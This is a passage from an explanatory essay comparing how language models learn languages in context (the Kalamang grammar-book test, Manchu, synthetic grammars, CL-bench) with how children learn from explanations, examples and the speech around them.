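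The researchers also tried a method that does not use in-context learning. They trained NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's parallel sentences, which takes about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but its 28.6 into English was well below Gemini's score. A conventional translation model like NLLB can't make use of grammatical explanations, so most of what helps with this test must be in the parallel sentences.

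The pattern held on a standard test of 1,012 sentences for Nepali and Guarani, two languages in Gemini's training data. Nepali scores barely changed with different prompts, but the grammar book lowered Guarani scores. When translating into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only its explanations.

### Where grammar did help

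Aycock and colleagues tried two other tasks to see whether the model could use grammatical information at all, since translation may have been the wrong test. In the first, Gemini had to pick the genuine Kalamang sentence over a version with two words swapped or all its words shuffled. The second was glossing, which means labelling each part of a word with its meaning or function. In *sorat*, for example, *sor* means "fish" and *-at* marks it as the object.

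For these tasks they also tried replacing Visser's explanations with a list of features from Grambank, a database that records such things as whether a language has a word like "the". The list combined with the parallel sentences did best on both tasks. It beat the sentences alone by up to 3% and the whole book by up to 8% at picking out genuine sentences. In glossing, Gemini labelled 46.1% of the word parts correctly with the combination, 45.4% with the sentences alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone.

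The glossing test had 447 words, so the feature list beat the sentences by only a handful of labels. The result for genuine sentences is a bit stronger, and it agrees with *Explain-then-Process* (2025), in which small models got better at judging whether English, Chinese and Russian sentences were grammatical after reading an explanation of the relevant rule. Those models already knew the languages, though, so the explanation probably helped them apply what they knew.

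Aycock and colleagues also criticized the original test for other reasons. Fifty short, easy sentences are too few to support broad conclusions. The human learner could have kept learning from the test sentences while translating them. Visser wrote her book to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it, so it may be a poor textbook for anyone.

Their own experiment has limits too, many of which they acknowledge. The test had only a hundred sentences, and none of the researchers spoke Kalamang. Most of the results come from one small model from 2024. Research they cite found that two systems had to differ by about three points on plain chrF before nine in ten people would agree on which was better, and several of the gaps between prompts are smaller than that. Accordingly, they conclude only that they found no evidence that models can make good use of grammatical explanations for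 translation.

### Newer models and Manchu

Later models have done well on the Kalamang test, but the published results mostly don't resolve the question about explanations. *MiniMax-01* (2025) reports scores for six models with no book, with half the book and the 375 parallel sentences, and with the whole book and the same sentences. On translation into Kalamang, all six scored between 48 and 55 on plain chrF with half the book, compared with 6 to 20 with no book. Adding the other half raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by about four points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by two, made no difference to MiniMax's own model, and lowered the score of the Chinese model Qwen-Long by two and a half.

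Meta's *Llama 4* page reports a similar result. Translating into Kalamang, Maverick, the larger of its two models, scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with all of it. Translating into English, it scored 46.4 and 46.7. One would expect this if the models relied mostly on the parallel sentences, which both versions of the prompt normally include. But the models may also have struggled with the longer prompt, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

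In *SIEVE*, Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026) used the Kalamang test to see whether a small model could absorb the book into its weights. They measured reasoning with two other tasks because, in their view, the Kalamang test depends more on memorisation. Their view fits what Aycock and colleagues found about vocabulary.

A second case is Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty that now has very few speakers but has good dictionaries, grammars and translated texts. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 337 Manchu sentences to translate into English and added one kind of help at a time. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much the runs of words in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

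With no help, GPT-4o scored 3.4. Dictionary entries for the words in the sentence raised this to 7.6, and ten parallel sentences similar to the one being translated raised it to 8.8. Adding grammar excerpts chosen to match the features of each sentence lowered the score slightly, unless the excerpts kept their own example sentences, in which case it rose only to 8.9. A separate measure of similarity in meaning fell by about a point. So picking out the relevant grammar did not help much either, which makes it less likely that Gemini failed with Kalamang only because the useful rules were hard to find in a long book.

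BLEU can make these translations look worse than they are. One model wrote "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant" where the correct version was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful", and scored 5. But BLEU penalises translations from all the prompts in the same way, so the comparison between prompts should still be valid.

Pei and colleagues also tested how much Manchu the models already knew. They replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant in the Manchu sentences, the dictionary and the examples, so that *amban* became *encep*. No model can have seen this language before. All of the models did slightly worse on it, and DeepSeek-V3's performance fell the most, perhaps because its large collection of Chinese text included more Manchu. The others did only a little worse, so most of their ability to translate Manchu came from the prompt.

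### Following rules without examples

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models can use grammar after all, under favourable conditions. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages and gave models only the rules, with no example sentences. Each rule says how to build a phrase in both languages at once. For English and Japanese, one rule would be

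VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

which says that a verb phrase puts the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. Other rules supply the words, so that "open" pairs with *akemasu* and "the box" with *hako wo*. Applying the rules step by step turns "I open the box" into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*. A computer generated the words and the sentences, so every sentence had a known correct translation, and the researchers counted only exact matches.

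GPT-5 was almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as grammars approached several thousand rules, about as many as a human language would need, and fell more gently as sentences grew longer. Most of its mistakes were with words, such as choosing the wrong one, omitting one or leaving one untranslated. Accuracy was also lower when the second language had verb endings for person and number that the first lacked. It dropped when the second language used the Cyrillic alphabet, dropped further with Hebrew, and was zero with Hebrew vowel marks.

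Word order, however, made almost no difference. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages put the object first and the subject last, yet GPT-5 did about as well when the second language used that order as when it used English word order. A model that relied on familiar patterns instead of the rules would have done worse, so this seems to me the best evidence that a model can follow a grammatical rule it has just read.

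Petty and colleagues used a different model and different material, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-5 would benefit more from Visser's explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did. A list of formal rules is far less ambiguous than a linguist's prose. GPT-5's successors are stronger, and their accuracy probably starts to drop at a larger grammar size.

The other study, *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests what models lacked. It compared three prompts using Xibe, a close relative of Manchu, and Chintang, a language of Nepal with about 5,000 speakers. The first prompt contained only dictionary entries, and the second added the grammar rules relevant to the sentence. The third arranged the same rules into a phrase-by-phrase guide to the sentence, which showed which words belonged together and left blanks for the model to fill in with translations.

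Another model then rated the translations from 0 to 100 for how much of the meaning they kept. The largest model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 38 on Chintang with the dictionary, 43 with the rules and 65 with the guide. On Xibe it scored 56, 60 and 63. The plain list of rules helped smaller models less reliably and sometimes lowered their scores, but most of them did better with the guide.

The guides relied on sentence diagrams that linguists had drawn by hand, so the model did not have to do the hard part, which is working out which rule applies where. When Pei and colleagues trained small models to write such guides, the models soon copied the format but often got the analysis wrong. One translated a Xibe sentence meaning "Cover ears while stealing a bell" as "He is robbing small bells at the ear", which has nearly all the right words but gets the relationships between them wrong. Lepori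 and colleagues found something similar with grids of words, where models encoded a structure from the context but could not use it.

In 2025, asking GPT-4o to analyse Manchu sentences before translating them also lowered its scores. That finding may not hold for newer models, which developers train to reason at length. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in many languages, turning on a model's reasoning improved translation in all 27 comparisons, but the gains were small and the test did not involve learning from a grammar book.

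### How much of the skill is new

The first test of whether a skill is new to a model is whether it was absent from training. Kalamang nearly passes this test, but less clearly every year. The test sentences have been online since November 2020, and researchers have since written about the language repeatedly. MiniMax's team found very little Kalamang in its own training data and suspected that its competitors had more. Without the grammar book, MiniMax's model scored 6.0 when translating into Kalamang, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 20.2. Knowing related languages can also help a model. Gemini translated the name Camat as "District Officer", which is what the word means in Indonesian.

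Enciphered Manchu passes this test more convincingly, although the cipher changes only the spelling, not the grammar. Invented languages can change the grammar too. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes a pair in which the ending *-jx* marks the present tense in one and the past in the other, and a grandfather is literally "he before before" someone.

Kalamang passes the second test, that the model does badly without the context. Guessing has no fixed score on chrF++, because any two sentences share some letters, but without the book Gemini scored 11.0 and 12.7, below the 18 or 19 that a mechanical word-for-word lookup achieved. Its English translations were fluent but unrelated to the originals, and it translated the sentence about kidney disease as "You are very kind".

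On the third test, transfer, the models translated sentences that were not in their prompts, and did so much better than word-for-word lookup, so they were not just copying. But a model that reads that *sor* means "fish" has learned a new name for something it already knew, as with "~foo", even if it learns several thousand such names at once. Combining Kalamang words according to Kalamang grammar would be a new skill, and Aycock and colleagues' results leave it unclear how much of that Gemini learned. GPT-5's success with unusual word orders is better evidence of a new skill, because it had to apply the rule itself to new sentences, though only in artificial languages.

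### An adult with a reference book

Google compared its model with a person who already spoke English and was learning Kalamang from written materials. This is an appropriate comparison because the model and the person have similar advantages. Such a learner knows what a verb is, can look up a word, and can guess that a sentence about a boat might mention its owner. The person also had to work from a book that few people would choose to learn from, so the comparison measures how well each can use a reference work, not how well people learn languages.

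A child learning Kalamang as a first language has none of this help. People do not pause between all their words, so the child must first find the words in a stream of speech and work out which differences between sounds matter. In the translation test, a linguist has already done this, and the model gets letters, with spaces between the words and often hyphens between their parts.

The child also has to learn what words mean without a translation. A one-year-old hearing *sor*, the Kalamang word for "fish", has to connect it with something people catch, cook and eat, and may be learning what a fish is at the same time. The model is given an English translation for every new word, and could score well on the test even if it knew about boats and fish only through English words.

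Children also use a language to ask for things, refuse them and get attention long before they can speak it well, and they learn from other people's reactions whether they have been understood. The model doesn't converse with Kalamang speakers. It translates isolated sentences, and a program compares its translations with the correct ones after it has finished.

An older child in a French lesson is a closer match, because that child has a first language to translate from, a textbook and a vocabulary list. However, the child usually also has a teacher who expects an answer in French.

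## Learning from explanations and learning from examples

A French teacher can state a rule, work through an example on the board, or set exercises and let the class find the rule for itself. Psychologists have compared these methods for decades, and the best one depends on the subject and on what the learner already knows. Similar experiments on language models also give mixed results. When models translated from Kalamang, most of the benefit came from sentences paired with translations and little came from the explanations, but models do far better on some other tasks when the prompt states the rule.

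### What helps people learn

*The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) compared students who solved a series of algebra problems with students who studied worked solutions, each followed by a similar problem to solve. Studying the solutions took less time, and those students then solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no advantage on problems with a different structure. Sweller's explanation is that a beginner searching for the next step has little attention left for noticing the general pattern. *Learning How to Solve Problems by Studying Examples* (Van Gog, Rummel and Renkl, 2019) reviews later research and reports the same advantage for novices.

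The advantage of worked examples shrinks as people learn, and it can reverse. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) describe trade apprentices who at first learned more from worked examples but, after more training, learned more from solving problems. Someone who already knows the steps has to spend effort matching the explanation to what they know.

Klahr and Nigam (2004), in *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, asked children of about eight to ten to design experiments with balls and ramps to find out what makes a ball roll further. A sound experiment changes one thing, such as the slope, and keeps everything else the same. Half the children watched an adult set up good and bad experiments and explain the difference. The others used the same ramps but got no teaching or feedback. Afterwards, 40 of the 52 taught children (77%)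 designed at least three sound experiments out of four, compared with 12 of 52 (23%) in the other group. The few who had discovered the method alone were as good at criticising other children's science posters as those who had learned it from the adult.

Few classrooms leave children to learn entirely on their own. Alfieri and colleagues (2011) pooled 164 studies in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* and found that children learned more from explicit teaching than from discovery without help. Discovery with guidance, such as feedback or prompts to explain, led to better learning than other forms of teaching.

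Teaching can also discourage exploration. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a new toy with several hidden features. When an adult deliberately taught them one feature, a tube that squeaked, the children played for less time and found fewer of the other features than children who had seen the adult set off the squeak by accident. This may have been sensible, since a teacher who knew of other features would probably have shown those too.

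First languages are different again, because children learn them without anyone stating the rules. The preschoolers who said "wugs" could not have explained how English forms plurals, and an explanation would not have helped them.

### One plural rule taught in three ways

A small invented example shows what rules and examples each contribute. A learner has to form the plurals of two new nouns, *pok* and *kren*. The teacher can give a rule:

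To make a noun plural, add *-ta*, but use *-to* after an *o*.

Or the teacher can give five examples:

- *mip* → *mipta*
- *sul* → *sulta*
- *gorek* → *gorekta*
- *bon* → *bonto*
- *talom* → *talomto*

Under the rule, the plural of *kren* must be *krenta*, because *kren* has no *o*. The plural of *pok* depends on what "after an *o*" means. It is *pokta* if the phrase means immediately after, and *pokto* if a consonant can come between.

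The examples don't settle which ending either word takes. The two nouns that take *-to* have *o* as their last vowel, but they are also the only two that end in *n* or *m*. A learner who thinks the vowel matters will say *pokto* and *krenta*, and one who thinks the consonant matters will say *pokta* and *krento*. The examples vary two things at once, a mistake that the children in Klahr and Nigam's study had to learn to avoid in their ramp experiments. A sixth example, *pok* → *pokto*, would rule out the explanation based on the consonant.

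When a learner has both the rule and the examples, the rule eliminates the consonant as an explanation, and the examples clarify the rule. *Bonto* shows that the *o* need not be the last letter, and *gorekta* shows that an *o* doesn't count if another vowel follows it.

| What the learner has | Plural of *pok* | Plural of *kren* | Noun after "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | *pokta* or *pokto* | *krenta* | Open |
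| Five examples | *pokta* or *pokto* | *krenta* or *krento* | Open |
| Rule and examples | *pokto* | *krenta* | Open |

Even together, the explanation and the examples don't show whether a noun should be plural after a number. English speakers would probably assume so, but Hungarian and Turkish use the singular there. Learners fill such gaps from what they already know. A Turkish speaker might suspect from the start that the vowel matters, because the Turkish plural ending depends on the last vowel of the noun. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the prior represents this existing knowledge.

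The rule also requires more of the learner, who has to know what "plural" means and be able to apply an instruction to a word.

### Stating a rule and using it

*An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) compared ways of teaching a task to four models, all now long out of date. The prompt gave the model either the rule or only examples. In another version, the model proposed five rules that might explain the examples, a scoring step picked the best one, and the model used it to answer.

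In one task, GPT-4-turbo saw five pairs of numbers generated by a function such as f(x) = 20x − 13, and had to work out f(15). The pairs included (4, 67) and (9, 167), which are enough to find the function, because the slope is 100 / 5 = 20 and the constant is 67 − 20 × 4 = −13. Yet the model's accuracy was only 30% when the prompt gave just the examples, compared with 96% when it stated the function. This gap is larger than the one between Klahr and Nigam's two groups, although the model only had to apply its rule to one number, while the children had to design new experiments.

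Letting models propose their own functions also helped a good deal, even though most of them were poor at finding the right one.

Another task used an invented language in which *lug* means "blue" and *bluf* means that the colour comes twice, so *lug bluf* is "blue blue". Giving models the correct rules helped all except the smallest, but GPT-4-turbo did better still with rules it had written itself, some of which were wrong. In Kalamang, most models gained little from a word list and a short sketch of the grammar, or from rules they had worked out from example sentences.

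Across these tasks, models' ability to propose rules was only weakly related to their ability to learn from examples. Some models answered correctly from examples without being able to state the rule, and some stated a useful rule but failed to use a correct one written by a person. People show both patterns too. A four-year-old can use plurals without being able to explain them, and many adults can recite a rule of French agreement but still break it.

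Newer models show signs of the same split. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of scientific thinking, scores a model's explanations and measures its error. GPT-5.4 scored 0.29 for explanation, about twice the score of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, but GPT-5.4's error was nearly ten times as large. The best models did well on both measures, so the split may matter less as models improve.

In *Do Different Prompting Methods Yield a Common Task Representation in Language Models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted the internal signal that determines which task a model does, once from prompts with examples and once from prompts with a short instruction. The two signals relied on different parts of the network, with some overlap. A model therefore doesn't seem to convert instructions and examples into one common form before acting on them, which would help explain why it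 can succeed with one and fail with the other. This difference is also a reason to give a model both instructions and examples.

### Tencent's CL-bench

These experiments used short rules. Tencent's *CL-bench* tests whether models can learn from much longer material, such as the legal system of a fictional country or the manual for an imaginary drone. To build it, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks. The experts invented some material, altered some real facts, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. Preparing each context and its tasks took about 20 hours. The input averages about 10,000 tokens, and just over half the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones.

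A model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the context, so the material passes the second test of a new skill. With the context, the ten models solved 17.2% on average, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%.

These scores look worse than they are because of how strict the marking is. Each task has an average of 16.6 requirements, and another model checks the answer against each one. The answer has to meet all of them. If a model met each requirement independently with probability p, it would solve a task with n requirements with probability

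pⁿ

A model with about a 92% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would match GPT-5.1's score on an average task. Mistakes actually tend to cluster in the same answers, so GPT-5.1 probably met less than 92% of the requirements, but it could still have learned much of the material in the tasks it failed.

In one failed task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind, and told the model to use a command that was not in the manual to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it offered left out the required airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. The response met two of the four requirements and scored zero.

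Some requirements also concern the format of the answer. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused something from it, and 35% had the wrong format. Many had more than one fault. A wrong format is a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the fictional law.

Models did worst in the category that included finding laws in data, where they solved 11.8% of tasks on average, about six points below the other categories. Dou and colleagues conclude that finding a rule is harder than applying one. This is plausible, but the category is a poor test of it because it also includes tasks about simulated environments, on which most models scored below 11%. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, which is better than its overall score, and 16.8% of those with observational data. The category also had the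 longest inputs, and all the models did worse as inputs got longer.

Success on tasks with stated rules varied just as much. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of those that involved applying regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those based on invented mathematics. Qwen 3 Max did over 25 points better at applying written regulations than at giving legal advice, which involves weighing evidence and working out whose interests are at stake. What the model has to do with a rule may therefore matter more than whether the context states it.

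All ten models now have stronger successors. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 17.6%, and its successor K2.5 scored 19.2%. Tencent's *Hy3 preview* page reports "solid gains" in learning from context for a later Tencent model. Models can also improve abruptly at discovering rules. On *DiscoverPhysics*, GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of the time on its first attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the time on its first attempt and 50% with five attempts.

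### Writing the explanation first

If a context is hard to use because its rules are buried in long documents, extracting them should help. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Context to Skills*, had models do this for *CL-bench*. One copy of a model wrote questions about the context, and a second tried to answer them using a written set of rules. When the second copy failed, further copies worked out what was missing and revised the rules. The process involved no human correction and left the model's weights unchanged.

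GPT-5.1 solved 21.1% of the tasks without the rules and 25.8% with them. In the category that included discovery, its score rose from 13.6% to 19.1%. The rules came entirely from material already in the model's context, so they stated the facts better without adding new ones. When GPT-5.1 was asked to read the context and write the rules in one go, its overall score rose by only one point. For the older GPT-4.1, rules written in one go lowered the score on applying stated rules from 14.8% to 12.3%.

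The quality of the explanation also mattered. GPT-4.1 gained almost as much from GPT-5.1's rules as from its own, but GPT-5.1 gained less than half as much from GPT-4.1's rules as from its own. More rounds of questions did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the rules from the first round and 14.7% with those from the fifth, because the questions became more extreme and the rules became too specialised. The full method avoided this by testing old versions of the rules and keeping the best.

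Students benefit from explanations too. In *Self-Explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) found that the students who learned the most from worked physics examples explained more of the steps to themselves.

### Showing a model the steps

In most model experiments, an "example" is a question with its answer. Sweller and Cooper's worked examples also showed every step, so they were partly explanations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used examples closer to these in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Google's PaLM eight school mathematics problems with the reasoning written out, and it solved 57% of new problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers.

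Later models write out their reasoning without being shown how, and examples can make them perform worse. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in its 2025 report on R1, a model trained to reason at length, that examples in the prompt consistently worsened the model's performance. The company advises users just to describe the problem and the format they want. This looks a lot like the expertise reversal in people, though DeepSeek doesn't show that the cause is the same. PaLM could already do some arithmetic, so its examples probably taught it more about how to set out an answer than about mathematics.

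### Where children and models find the same things hard

School-age children learning to design experiments and older students beginning algebra learn more easily from a good explanation or a worked solution than from unaided practice. Models show the same pattern with linear functions and, much less clearly, on CL-bench. However, the tasks differ because the children in Klahr and Nigam's study had to decide which experiments to run, while the models in these two tests received data that someone else had collected.

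Expertise makes explanations less useful to people, and sometimes to models. Besides R1's trouble with examples, Gemini already knew some Guarani and did worse at it when given the grammar book, though the longer prompt may have been the cause. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 gained nearly as much from written rules as the weaker GPT-4.1 did. The benchmark's material included the law of a country invented by an expert, which no model knew beforehand. This suggests that the value of an explanation depends on how well a model knows the particular material, rather than on its general ability.

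In language learning, the order partly reverses. Preschoolers learn grammar from use, much as Gemini relied on the paired sentences for Kalamang, though probably for different reasons. A three-year-old doesn't know what a verb or an object is, so a grammatical rule means nothing to them. A language model has learned these terms, so its difficulty lies more in working out which rule applies where.

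## How much a child takes in and how much a context window holds

Preschoolers who learn grammar from use have a lot of speech to learn from. A young child in an English-speaking home around Denver, Colorado, hears adults say about 12,300 words in a twelve-hour day. At that rate, a child has heard more than 13 million words by the age of three, while the Kalamang grammar book in Gemini's context window had only about 100,000.

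### Twelve thousand words a day

The Denver figure comes from 329 families who recorded their children, aged two months to four years, between 2006 and 2009. About once a month, each child wore a small recorder in a pocket for a whole day, and software picked out the adult voices and estimated the number of words. Adults spoke about a fifth more words around babies under five months, but after that the count hardly changed with age. It varied much more between families, roughly two thirds of which averaged between 8,400 and 17,000 words a day.

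The software counted clear adult speech within about ten feet, whether or not the adult was talking to the child. It left out television, overlapping voices and other children. Bulgarelli (2026), in *Beyond adult speech*, argues that theories of language learning should consider other children's speech, because children around the world spend much of their time together. So 12,000 words a day is a reasonable round number for adult speech but too low for everything a child hears.

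*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) provides much denser recordings, made with cameras and microphones in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. It collected roughly 2,000 to 6,000 hours of transcribed speech for each infant. The project also compared how often particular words occurred in eight of the homes and in a standard collection of child language. About half the words had matching frequencies in fewer than five of these nine sources, and no family's speech matched the average across families.

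### The 30-million-word gap

The best-known figure for how many words children hear is a difference between families. Betty Hart and Todd Risley (1995) visited 42 American families for an hour a month. They estimated that by age four, children in families on welfare had heard 30 million fewer words than the children of professionals. They based this estimate on six children in the poorest group and 13 in the richest. They also extrapolated from single hours to 14-hour days, and they often recorded in the early evening, when families talk a lot.

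In Denver the gap was much smaller. Children whose mothers had a college degree heard about 3,000 more words a day than the others, a difference of roughly four million by age four. A gap of 30 million appeared only between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2%. Short recordings generally seem to inflate word counts. In a study of 44 infants, hour-long videos contained two to four times as many nouns per minute as day-long audio recordings of the same infants.

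*Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 40,000 hours of day-long recordings from 12 countries. A mother's education predicted neither how much adults talked nor how much the child did. For every 100 extra adult vocalisations an hour, children produced 27 more of their own, though this may be partly because talkative children draw more talk from adults. The study counted bursts of speech rather than words, so it can't confirm the Denver figure.

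Hart and Risley may still have been right that a difference exists. Bergelson and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which social class correlated at 0.34 with speech addressed to infants but only 0.09 with all the speech around them. Hart and Risley were interested in words addressed to the child, while the Denver recorders picked up all the speech around the child. The gap Hart and Risley reported looks much too large whichever speech is counted.

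### Children whom adults rarely address

Whether we count all speech near a child or only speech to the child makes an even bigger difference outside wealthy countries. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) studied the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who live by farming, fishing and hunting. Observers in six villages noted every half hour what each person was doing, making nearly 44,000 direct observations. People spent less than one minute of each daylight hour talking one-to-one to a child under four, a quarter of the time they spent talking to others who were present. The method may miss some speech to children because it didn't count speech to a group.

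Tsimane children have about eight people around them at any moment and overhear conversation for around ten minutes an hour, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers study the universality of language acquisition in children* (2017). Estimates of how much speech they hear depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024) recorded 24 Tsimane children for a day. Including background and overlapping voices quadrupled the estimate they got from near, clear speech alone.

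Counting only adults' speech would also miss much of the speech around children in some places. Cristia and colleagues describe earlier recordings in a Mayan community, where other children produced 60% of the sentences around one-year-olds, compared with 8% in American homes. People addressed about an eleventh as many utterances to the Mayan one-year-olds as to one-year-olds in Chicago.

These children all learn to talk, so either a small amount of directed speech is enough or overheard speech teaches more than many researchers assumed. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* supports the second explanation, at least for common nouns. The study tracked the gaze of 21 Tseltal Mayan infants, aged 5 to 15 months, whose mothers carried them on their backs most of the day.

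### How much of a childhood fits in the window

At 12,000 words a day, a child hears about 4.4 million words a year and 22 million by the age of five, or roughly 29 million tokens. The fifth year is an extrapolation, because the Denver recordings stopped at age four.

A million-token window holds about 750,000 words, about as many as a child hears in two months. Meta has advertised a window of ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which would hold about 20 months' worth, though a model may not be able to use all of so long a text. The Kalamang grammar has about as many words as a child hears in eight days. Only about 18,000 of those words were in examples, and presumably half of those were English translations, so Gemini was given less Kalamang than the amount of English a toddler in Denver hears in a day.

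The total is different for Tsimane children, who are spoken to for one minute an hour, or 12 minutes over a twelve-hour day. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a talk in English, that is about 1,900 words a day and 2.8 million by age four. A million-token window would hold more than a year of this speech.

All of this treats speech as a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice, who is speaking and what they are pointing at. A model that takes in sound and pictures uses far more tokens. According to Google's 2025 documentation, its Gemini models used 32 tokens for each second of sound. Video with sound, sampled at just one frame a second, took about 300 tokens a second at the standard resolution and about 100 at a lower one. An hour of video at the standard resolution therefore takes slightly more than a million tokens.

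| What the child takes in | In a million tokens | In ten million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adult speech near a Denver child, as text | Two months | 20 months |
| The same speech, as sound | One week | Ten weeks |
| One-to-one speech to a Tsimane child, as text | More than a year | All of it up to age four |
| Video with sound | One to three hours | Nine to 28 hours |

The table compares storage, so it is weak evidence about learning. It shows that a million-token window could hold between a week and two months of the talk around a toddler, but no more than about three hours of what the toddler sees. Even two months of talk is an incomplete sample of what people say in a home. As Raviv and colleagues added randomly chosen days from one family's recordings, the word frequencies approached those of the whole collection only slowly, because so many words are rare.

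### Raw and useful information

The eye takes in far more than any of these windows could hold. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that one light-sensitive cone cell transmits about 270 bits a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The six million cones in one eye therefore transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, can carry about 100 million bits a second at most, so the retina compresses the signal at least tenfold before it reaches the nerve.

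What people do with all this is remarkably slow. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Zheng and Meister find similar rates across very different activities. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded takes in about 12 bits a second, and one who memorises long strings of binary digits takes in about five. Their table also lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so "about ten" is a rough figure. An error of a factor of four hardly affects the gap they want to explain, which is a factor of a hundred million.

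Redundancy explains part of the difference. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar colours, and most of the scene is still there a moment later. Uncompressed high-definition video runs at about 1.5 billion bits a second, close to the rate for the cones. Viewers lose very little when it is compressed to a high-quality YouTube stream, which Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts at about 8 million bits a second.

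The rest of the difference depends on what counts as useful. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it doesn't. The typist also sees the desk, the window and the weather, but these don't count because they don't affect the text.

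A child looking around a kitchen has no such task, and might be learning from all of it. Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much. They discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world where lines pointed within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 180. Even if they adapted perfectly, they learned only

log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

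This argument works for the general statistics of scenes, which are similar across the field of view. It is less convincing for faces, tools and the way to the park, which a child has to learn separately. The figure of 10 bits a second is good evidence of how fast people act on information, but much weaker evidence of how much a child learns.

Whether a child or a model takes in more data can depend on how the data is measured. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about half a million times the amount of speech a child hears by age five. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this comparison ignores vision, and that a four-year-old has taken in far more data than the largest language models. Twelve waking hours a day for five years come to about 22,000 hours. At full capacity, one optic nerve would carry about 1,000 terabytes in that time, while 15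 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes. But if those 22,000 hours were encoded the way Gemini encodes video, they would come to about 24 billion tokens, and Llama 3's training data would be about 600 times larger.

LeCun's calculation is right about the amount of raw signal, but most of that signal is redundant, so it overstates how much a child has to learn from. Counting words understates it, because a parent saying "ball" while rolling one gives a child more information than the word on a page. A more direct approach is to train a model on what a child saw and heard, and test what it learns.

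### What child-sized input can teach

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of recordings from a head-mounted camera that an Australian boy wore for a few hours a week between the ages of six and 25 months. The 61 hours covered about 1% of his waking life over that period and yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, which contained about a quarter of a million words. A million-token context window could hold the words but not the video.

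Their model had one network for images and one for utterances, each of which turned its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusted the weights so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment produced similar lists, while mismatched frames and words produced different ones. The training data had no labels showing which object a word referred to, so the model had to learn this from what tended to be in view when people said the word.

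In the test, the model was given a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four frames of the boy's recordings. It was right 62% of the time across 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 67%. On clean photographs from outside the recordings, the model's accuracy fell to 35% across 64 words.

So a small part of one child's experience contains enough information to link some nouns to the things they name, without any inborn knowledge of language. The result doesn't show that the boy learned this way. Unlike the model, he could reach for objects, and he heard speech as sound rather than receiving a transcript. The model also went through the same recordings many times, and it wasn't tested on grammar or conversation.

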